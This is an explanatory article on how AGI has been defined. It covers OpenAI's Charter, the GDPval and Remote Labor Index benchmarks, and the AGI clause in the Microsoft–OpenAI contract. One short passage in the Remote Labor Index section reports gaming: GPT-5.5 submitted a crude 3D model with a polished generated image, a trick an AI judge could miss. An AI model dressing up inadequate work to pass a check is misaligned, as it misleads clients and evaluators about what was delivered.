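# Competing Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence

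## Where the term AGI came from and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks a person can, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Several AI companies say they aim to build it, but researchers have never agreed on what would count as AGI.

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on it as roughly the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The article also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test on which Astra had just scored 99.9%, said the score was not proof of AGI. Both had the same results, and they disagreed largely because they meant different things by the term.

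### Two coinings

The earliest reported use of the phrase is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud argued that molecular-scale factories that copy themselves and "advanced artificial general intelligence" would upset the military balance between great powers. His reasoning explains why he defined the term as he did. He wrote that people limit how fast a country can arm because they get tired, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse to fight. A self-running war machine still lacked a general substitute for the brain.

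Mark Gubrud defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would normally require a human mind. They did not have to work like a brain or be conscious, as long as they could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

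The phrase did not spread from there. A few years later Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, needed a title for a book he was editing with Cassio Pennachin about attempts to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. By Goertzel's account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) date it to 2001 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

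Goertzel was lukewarm about the name. He told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that he adopted it because nobody sent him anything better (*Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, 2013). The word "general" especially bothered him, since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. This is true of people too. Pennachin and Goertzel point out in the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, that most people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem is put in a familiar social setting.

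The book came out at the end of November 2006 but is dated 2007. Burnell and colleagues reproduce its definition, which covers systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied, complex problems and learn to solve new ones "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". Pennachin and Goertzel go further in their chapter, describing a program that runs itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

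The two definitions describe different machines. A system that ran a factory very well under orders but had no understanding of itself could meet Gubrud's definition and would fail the 2007 one. A self-directed program that learned new kinds of problem about as well as a bright ten-year-old would arguably meet the 2007 definition, which sets no human standard, but it would be useless for the military work Gubrud had in mind. When Burnell and colleagues quoted Gubrud's sentence in 2026, they left out the words "industrial or military", which are a clue to why he wanted the definition.

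### From a fringe field to company missions

For years, working on AGI was bad for a researcher's career. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". In 2006 he and Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, partly because they hoped a better-known field would make it easier to raise money for their own project. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he realised there how many AI researchers had AGI projects of their own but kept quiet about them for fear of what colleagues would think. A full conference followed in Memphis in 2008 and became an annual event.

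Goertzel deliberately kept the conferences open to every method, so the participants were united by a goal, which they described loosely. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of a 2012 volume from the same circle, Wang and Goertzel roughly define AGI as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. This definition leaves out the feelings and self-control included in 2007.

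Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In its short overview *AGI*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, cites OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek as companies that have said they intend to build AGI. The term's meaning changed in the process. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence (AI that outperforms all people across a wide range of tasks), or are really asking whether the machine is conscious. Goertzel considers the human level only "an arbitrary point" on the way to greater intelligence.

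### What a definition has to settle

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the announcement came with "no definitions" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). To support or refute such an announcement, a definition must settle at least six things. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compared nine definitions before proposing its own, and found that even a popular one leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

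A definition must first settle which tasks count. A system may be able to plan a dinner and scale up the recipe but not chop an onion. Whether that counts against it depends on whether the list of tasks includes cooking. Marcus includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen among his tests for AGI, while Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirements. Limiting the list to paid work changes it again, because some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price.

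Applying any such list requires a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A benchmark is always a sample, with a few hundred questions representing everything on the list, and its score is much less informative if the answers were in the system's training data. Burnell and colleagues therefore want the questions kept private and an independent party to check both the questions and the results.

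A score also needs a human comparison, usually a human baseline, which is the scores of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Researchers often express the comparison as a percentile, the share of that group that the system outperforms, and this figure can vary widely with the choice of group. Suppose a system translates letters from Portuguese into English. In a town of 1,000 adults, 20 read Portuguese, and all 20 translate better than the system does. The system outperforms the other 980, which puts it at the 98th percentile of the town, even though it ranks below everyone there who can read Portuguese.

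A definition that compares a system with humans must specify which humans. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because they want to see the range of human ability. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, which is a much harder standard to meet. Either group is a reasonable choice, but other definitions say only "humans", without specifying whether this means an average person, a competent professional or the best in the world. The people should also get the same instructions and the same access to outside tools as the system, or the two scores will measure different things.

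A definition must also settle how many of the tasks a system must do, and how well. Generality is the breadth of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and performance is how well it does a task, usually compared with people. Musser's example of high performance without generality is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at a narrow task. The first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Under a definition that requires only generality, AGI arrived years ago, which is what Agüera y Arcas argues.

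The two are harder to combine because AI systems usually have what is called a jagged profile, meaning they are far above people on some tasks and below them on others. Suppose one pupil scores 95 in nine subjects and 5 in the tenth, while another scores 70 in all ten. The first has the better average, 86 against 70, but only the second has passed everything. A definition that averages over tasks favours the first kind of system, a definition that requires every task favours the second, and a definition based on "most tasks" lets a system fail badly at some tasks if it succeeds at enough others. Burnell and colleagues lean towards requiring everything, because they think a serious weakness in any one area of cognition will probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do. Gubrud partly anticipated the problem in 1997, when he guessed that AI would develop in "varied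 and unexpected forms" and bypass human equivalence altogether.

A system can also pass a test without having any effect on the world, just as a surgeon who emigrates and drives a taxi while waiting for a licence can still operate but isn't helping any patients. For Morris and colleagues, ability is enough. They argue that if AGI required actual use, whether a machine qualified would depend partly on laws, ethical worries and social resistance, which are facts about society. A reasonable objection is that a system can do well on tests and then perform poorly at work. Burnell and colleagues themselves insist that cognitive testing cannot replace trials in the setting where people will use the system. Some definitions ignore ability and measure effects, such as profits or economic growth. These definitions are easier to check, but they are slower to recognise a capable system that nobody has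 yet put to work.

Autonomy is how far a system works without a person directing or checking each step. A travel agent who hears "two weeks somewhere warm" and returns a full set of bookings is more autonomous than one who calls the customer before choosing every flight and hotel. The holiday may be identical, but in the second case the customer has made most of the decisions. The 2007 book associated the word with a program that had predispositions of its own. Later definitions mostly use it in the travel agent's sense, but they differ on how much a system must do without supervision. For the purposes of its overview, METR sets the threshold at automating the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

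Finally, a definition must settle whether it is the model alone or the model with its harness that is being tested. A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. To play a game or use a computer, it needs a harness, which is the software that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions during a test. The harness can greatly affect the result. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which discards that reasoning after every move. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the model was the same in both runs.

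A definition of AGI must settle whether to judge a model alone or together with its tools and surrounding software. Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system, including built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together, the parts may not be cleanly separable, and people do not use a stripped-down model. They admit the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone writes better software around it, much as if a person became smarter by being handed a calculator. A definition can take either approach, but if it does not specify one, two people could correctly give Astra scores of 62.7% and 99.9%.

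### The main definitions in brief

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Journalists attributed a financial definition to OpenAI and Microsoft, with a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" uses a scale instead of a single threshold, and a system moves up as it outperforms a larger percentage of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. Other proposals divide human cognition into separate faculties, test each one, and build a score or profile from the results.

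Anthropic's mission refers to transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on society comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines by a list of abilities. The ARC Prize Foundation focuses on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Forecasting platforms need questions that can eventually be resolved, so they specify the tests a system would have to pass.

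## OpenAI's Charter and economically valuable work

In April 2018 OpenAI published a short Charter setting out its principles. Its mission statement defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 10 April, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) had repeated the phrase and interpreted it as machines "smarter than people". That is a different claim, though OpenAI later used nearly the same words as The Next Web.

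The Charter contains no test or list of jobs, so anyone applying the definition has only its eleven words to work from.

### What the words require

"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that only helps, such as a program that drafts translations for a person to correct line by line. It is unclear how much supervision "highly" allows. A junior lawyer, for example, does valuable work even though a partner reads every contract before it goes out.

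"Outperform" literally means doing better, so a system that exactly matched people at every job would not meet the definition. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether better means higher quality, greater speed or lower cost. Most clients might choose a market report that is slightly worse than an analyst's if it takes four minutes and costs a dollar.

"Humans" presumably means people who do the work for a living, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a system has to beat the typical dentist or the best one.

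"Most" suggests more than half, but the share could be measured in jobs, tasks, hours or wages. Some people set a much higher threshold. METR's overview, for example, requires the "vast majority" of non-physical work.

"Economically valuable work" is the hardest phrase to define. A chef who cooks dinner is clearly doing such work, but it's less clear whether a parent who cooks the same dinner at home is. Physical work certainly qualifies, because people pay for nursing, bricklaying and fruit picking, and the Charter makes no exception for it. METR's restriction to non-physical work is therefore an addition to OpenAI's definition. Without that restriction, a system could meet the definition only if it had a capable robot body or if desk work alone made up most economically valuable work.

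The Charter also doesn't say who decides when a system qualifies as AGI. This matters because OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements. Someone would therefore have to estimate a rival's chance of building AGI, which OpenAI has never defined exactly. A contract with Microsoft later depended on the same term, so who decides became a commercial question as well.

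### Hours, wages and falling prices

Whether a system meets the Charter's definition of AGI can depend on whether work is measured by wages or by hours. In a hypothetical country, office work earns 60% of all wages but makes up only 45% of all hours worked, and physical work accounts for the rest. A new system outperforms people at every kind of office work but can't do any physical work. It outperforms people at "most" work if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours, so people who agree on exactly what the system does can still disagree about whether it is AGI.

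The wage figure also changes once people start using the system. Suppose total wages were 100, with 60 for office work and 40 for physical work, and the system then halves the price of office work. Office work is now worth 30 out of 70, or 43%, so the system no longer qualifies as AGI, even though its abilities have not declined. Any price fall of more than a third would have the same effect. In practice, people would probably buy more office work at the lower price, which would raise its share again by an amount nobody could know in advance.

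Economists deal with this kind of problem by fixing prices at a base year. The same method would work here, but someone would have to choose the year.

Jobs change, just as prices do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who did calculations for a living. Electronic calculators took over their work but could not do the new jobs they retrained for. Similarly, the system might no longer outperform people at most work if the office workers in the imaginary country all moved into a new occupation that it was bad at. Mazeika and colleagues think general AI may be different, because a system that could do all of today's remote work would probably have the broad skills to learn tomorrow's too. They may be right, but no system they tested came close to doing all of today's remote work.

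Prices and demand have been changing on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the average income per contract fell 13%. The article also cites a count of more than 2.2 million Upwork listings from 2025, in which writing jobs fell by 32% and translation jobs by 20%. A count of listings can't show how much of the decline was due to AI and how much to a weak market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. The two sources group contracts differently, so both findings could be true. Either way, AI is already changing the prices that someone might use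 to measure "most economically valuable work".

### GDPval

Nobody has tested a system against the Charter's definition directly. The two closest attempts are benchmarks released in October 2025, one of which is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year, including real estate brokers, film editors and police supervisors. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they are the occupations with the largest total pay among those that are mainly digital, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks, weighted by factors such as importance, are digital.

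People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quotation as a spreadsheet. There are 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and each takes a professional about seven hours on average.

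The researchers compared models with people on a subset of 220 tasks. A professional from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, making nine comparisons per task for each model. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, so taste plays a part in the scores.

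Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. (The paper also describes models as matching or beating experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit that number.)

Scores rose quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison published by the research group Epoch AI, gives a top score of 74% as of February 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. The word "outperform" matters for that second result, because GPT-5.2 did as well as or better than the professional in most comparisons but strictly better in only half.

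Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has published newer scores from its own version of GDPval, which compares models only with each other. It gives them Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. Because the comparison includes no human work, even a very high rating can't show that a model outperforms people. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that GPT-6 Astra, the model whose launch OpenAI's president linked to the arrival of AGI, scored about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra also took far fewer steps per task, 24 against 45, so it may have scored lower because it did less work.

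GDPval also gives some idea of what autonomy is worth. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens when a professional asks a model for a first attempt, checks it, and does the whole task personally if the attempt isn't good enough. A task takes the professional 404 minutes on average, and checking takes 109. GPT-5 needs only about four and a half minutes, and its attempt is good enough 39% of the time. The expected time is therefore:

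4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 works 90 times faster than the professional, but using it makes the professional only about 1.12 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, the professional would have finished sooner working alone. Checking and redoing the model's work takes up most of the time it could save, and a highly autonomous system in the Charter's sense would presumably need much less of both. The calculation leaves out the harm that skipping the check could cause. When other professionals reviewed the cases that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its attempts catastrophic, meaning the work would do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis.

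The tasks are also more clearly specified than most jobs. Each request contains everything the model needs, whereas employees often have to find out what their boss wants. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The benchmark leaves out physical work and tasks that require talking to other people or using a company's own software.

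### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, instead collected whole projects, most of which a client had already paid a freelancer to do. Scale AI says it chose freelance work because such work gives the clearest view of what AI agents can do on their own.

Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. They collected 550 projects, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after checking. One project was to make a 3D model of earbuds with five product animations, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633. The medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large projects raise the averages.

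For each project, three evaluators look at the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the AI's work. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the job ordered, and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The share of projects an AI passes is its automation rate. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, far more than GDPval's graders, though Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

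In the first results, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of only 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had 2.1%, and GPT-5 had 1.7%. Many of the failures were basic, such as files that wouldn't open or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Scores here also depend on whether projects are counted or weighted by value. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but the ones it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 passed the same share of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

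Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure of falling prices called "autoflation". They take the fixed set of projects and add up the cost of having each one done acceptably by the cheapest method, human or AI. Autoflation is the percentage by which this total is lower than the cost of using only freelancers. Suppose freelancers charge $1,000 for the whole set, and an AI can do one $200 project for $10. The total drops to $810, so autoflation is 19%. Because the projects and the freelancers' prices stay fixed, autoflation avoids the problem of the imaginary country, where cheap office work made the system look less important. However, it can't account for new kinds of work.

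Scores have since gone up a lot. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from July 2026 of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous best was 4.17%. (Fable 5's score is 16.1% in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.)

Part of the increase comes from a better harness. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The agents in the July 2026 tests had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Better conditions probably don't explain most of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the software and time limit. The comparison between the newest models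 also isn't perfectly even, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50. Fable 5 costs more to run and would otherwise have run out of money on many projects.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from humans. In one project, the client had asked for images of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model, and GPT-5.5 submitted a crude model along with a good-looking picture from an image generator. A judge can miss this trick unless it opens the 3D file and looks at it. Artificial Analysis's GDPval ratings also come from an AI judge, so they may be a fair guide to which model is better but a poor guide to how good any of them is.

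### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, which suggests that it can do most economically valuable work, but its score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index strongly suggests that it cannot.

Much of the gap is probably due to the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the results are usually text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index requires results that an evaluator can look at or listen to, so it includes a lot of design, video and audio, which AI models are worse at. Brand and Burnham also point to its longer projects, but that explanation looks weaker now that the Center for AI Safety has found that models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. On GDPval, they did do worse on longer tasks. Models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing a piece of music, but they can finish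 some long programming jobs in minutes.

Whole projects also leave more room for failure, because one bad part, such as a corrupted file in an animated advertisement, can make the whole project unacceptable to the client. Suppose a project has ten parts, an AI has a 90% chance of doing each part acceptably, and the chances are independent. The AI would do well on a test that scored each part separately, but it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

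Another explanation, from Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, is that GDPval gives models detailed instructions while freelance clients leave a lot unsaid. GPT-5's trouble with the shortened requests shows that this can matter. But Brand and Burnham say both benchmarks provide all the necessary information, and Mazeika and colleagues asked freelancers for missing materials when a project was incomplete, so the difference may be smaller than it seems.

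Even perfect scores on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not meet the Charter's definition. GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations in the wage data it uses, and the Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Neither includes physical work or conversations with clients. Brand and Burnham expect that a model with top scores would change office jobs roughly as AI has already changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time assigning them and checking the results. That would be a very large change, but people would still direct the work, and the Charter's definition requires a highly autonomous system.

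### OpenAI's other definitions

By 2023 OpenAI was also describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a phrase that appears in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Unlike the Charter's definition, this one mentions neither work nor autonomy. A system could meet it even if it only answered questions brilliantly and never did anything unless asked. Another system could fall short of it and still take over a great deal of paid work, because many jobs depend more on patience and reliability than on being clever. Neither benchmark was built to test whether a system is "generally smarter", and it isn't obvious how to test that.

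In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a five-stage scale for tracking progress towards AGI. The first stage is chatbots, which can hold a conversation. The second is "reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools. The third is agents that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, the fourth is "innovators" that can come up with new ideas, and the fifth is "organizations" that can do the work of an entire organisation. At the time, OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and thought it was close to the second.

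The scale is easier to picture than the Charter's definition, but a system could reach the top stage without meeting that definition. A system that could run an insurance company with no staff would reach the top stage even if it couldn't do anything outside insurance. It would then outperform people at only a small part of all paid work. Systems also may not reach the stages in order. One with uneven abilities could contribute a new idea in mathematics before anyone would trust it to spend three days booking travel.

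*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a more recent statement from OpenAI, repeats that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone but, unlike the 2018 Charter, doesn't define the term. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes more about who will hold power over AI. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online considered this the main change from the Charter.

### Ability, price and use

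*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, credits the Charter's definition with judging a system by what it can do, regardless of its internal workings, and with using economic value, which can at least be measured. The paper places the definition on its own scale but also raises two objections.

Morris and colleagues' first objection is that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They accept that markets reward these abilities indirectly, since novels sell and a chief executive who understands people may do a better job, but they doubt that this captures the abilities fully. For example, a woman who is very good at comforting her grieving friends uses a real ability that nobody pays her for.

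The second objection is that a system produces economic value only when people use it, so whether it meets the definition could depend on the legal and social obstacles that Morris and colleagues wanted to exclude.

The best reply to the second objection is the Charter's wording. "Outperform" describes what a system can do, and "economically valuable" describes the work. Neither requires the system to earn anything. If a program reads X-rays better than radiologists, it outperforms them at valuable work even if every hospital bans it. Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval partly because ability can be tested long before a technology spreads. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so anyone relying on economic figures would have noticed them very late. The objection is much stronger against a definition based on profits, like the $100 billion threshold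 attributed to OpenAI and Microsoft.

A supporter of the Charter can answer the first objection by saying that paid work is what the public cares about. People who worry about AGI mostly want to know what will happen to their jobs and wages. A definition that gave a system credit for comforting the bereaved wouldn't help an accountant much with that question. This defence is reasonable, but a supporter who makes it partly concedes the objection, because it implies that the Charter defines an economically important technology and uses the word "intelligence" rather loosely.

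The two replies are also hard to combine. The first depends on the definition being about ability and the second on people caring about effects, but strong test results have so far not brought large effects. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval while AI's actual impact on the economy remained "muted". An accountant could therefore learn that a system had met the Charter's definition and still not know whether to look for another job.

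## The Microsoft contract that depended on AGI

For several years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI built AGI. The companies therefore had to agree on what AGI meant, or at least on who would decide, and their answer kept changing.

### "Pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit and needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In its announcement, OpenAI said that selling a product would be the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but didn't have to.

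The contract came out only in 2026, during a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to publish admitted exhibits each day, and the 36-page agreement from 2019 was among them. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of a post from The Verge's trial coverage, the contract uses the Charter's definition, with "systems" changed to "a system". The change could matter because the contract seems to require a single system that outperforms people at most work, while a collection of specialised programs that did so together might meet the Charter's definition.

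Because the definition was so vague, whoever applied it had a lot of power. According to OpenAI's website, the non-profit's board was responsible for applying it. The website also excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, in a passage that Musk's lawyers quoted in a complaint republished by HackerNoon. Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the board, according to Fortune, but had not taken it up in 2019. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* describes the clause as a vague trigger that only OpenAI could pull.

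OpenAI had also capped how much its investors could earn. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined the company building a superintelligence, paying the investors their capped return and telling them "bye". Actually declaring AGI would have been risky for OpenAI too, since it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set a financial test for AGI. Neither company had disclosed the agreement, and the report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the main passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors,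 including Microsoft, were entitled, which was about $100 billion.

So the figure came from OpenAI's promises to investors, not from research on intelligence. If OpenAI had promised them half as much, a system half as profitable could have counted as AGI under the contract.

The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the profit requirement was added to a test much like the Charter's. If a system had to pass both tests, the added requirement could only delay the point at which it counted as AGI. That protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer cut it off by announcing that a clever but unprofitable model was AGI. The delay could have been long, since OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

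The passage that Willison quotes refers to the ability to generate profits, which is a forecast and therefore harder to check than past profits. Suppose a new system makes a profit of $2 billion in its first year. If its profits stay the same, it will need 50 years to earn $100 billion. If they double every year, it will pass that total in its sixth year. Someone who expects steady profits and someone who expects rapid growth could therefore look at the same accounts and disagree about whether the system is already AGI. The Decoder's summary leaves out the word "ability" and says that systems need to generate the returns. That test would be simpler to apply, but a system would count as AGI much later.

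Either version depends as much on the company's business as on its AI system. If two companies owned identical systems, the one with cheaper electricity and fewer competitors would reach the threshold first, and a company that gave its system away might never reach it.

### The expert panel

The companies revised their agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Four things still depended on AGI:

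- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of Azure, its cloud service, to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- The agreement to share revenue would last until the panel verified AGI, although the payments would be spread over a longer period.
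- If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI itself, limits on computing power would apply to its models until AGI was declared.

Differences in the wording of these terms could have caused trouble. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had verified it in September, the computing limits would have ended in March and the revenue sharing in September. OpenAI's summary doesn't make clear when Microsoft's exclusive rights would have ended.

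Microsoft would have lost much less than under the original clause. It could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and it kept the rights to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) even if its research rights ended. It could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions.

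A lot of money still depended on the panel. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If that revenue were $50 billion a year, each year the panel waited would cost OpenAI another $10 billion. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a reason to want a late one, so it mattered who chose the experts. OpenAI declined to give The Verge details for *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

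According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies also hadn't disclosed the panel's criteria or what they meant by AGI. TechRadar was more optimistic and called AGI "a formal, technical milestone" under the new deal, but experts can't verify that AGI has been reached without a definition of it. If the panel had only the Charter's wording, its members would have had to decide for themselves whether to measure work by hours or wages and whether physical work mattered. One member could reasonably have cited GDPval and another the Remote Labor Index.

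OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, The Decoder reports, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been dismissive of companies declaring that they had reached an AGI milestone. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred the goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They planned to "define what that means" when the time came, which would leave OpenAI free to set that standard as well.

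### From a definition to a date

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the terms of October 2025 still applied, and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The companies didn't give the definition's wording, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it still included the $100 billion test.

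Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced changes to the agreement in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a revenue share at the same percentage through 2030, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

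The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, but added "as far as I can tell". The Verge came to the same conclusion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported as fact that the companies had scrapped the clause. It quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who said the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

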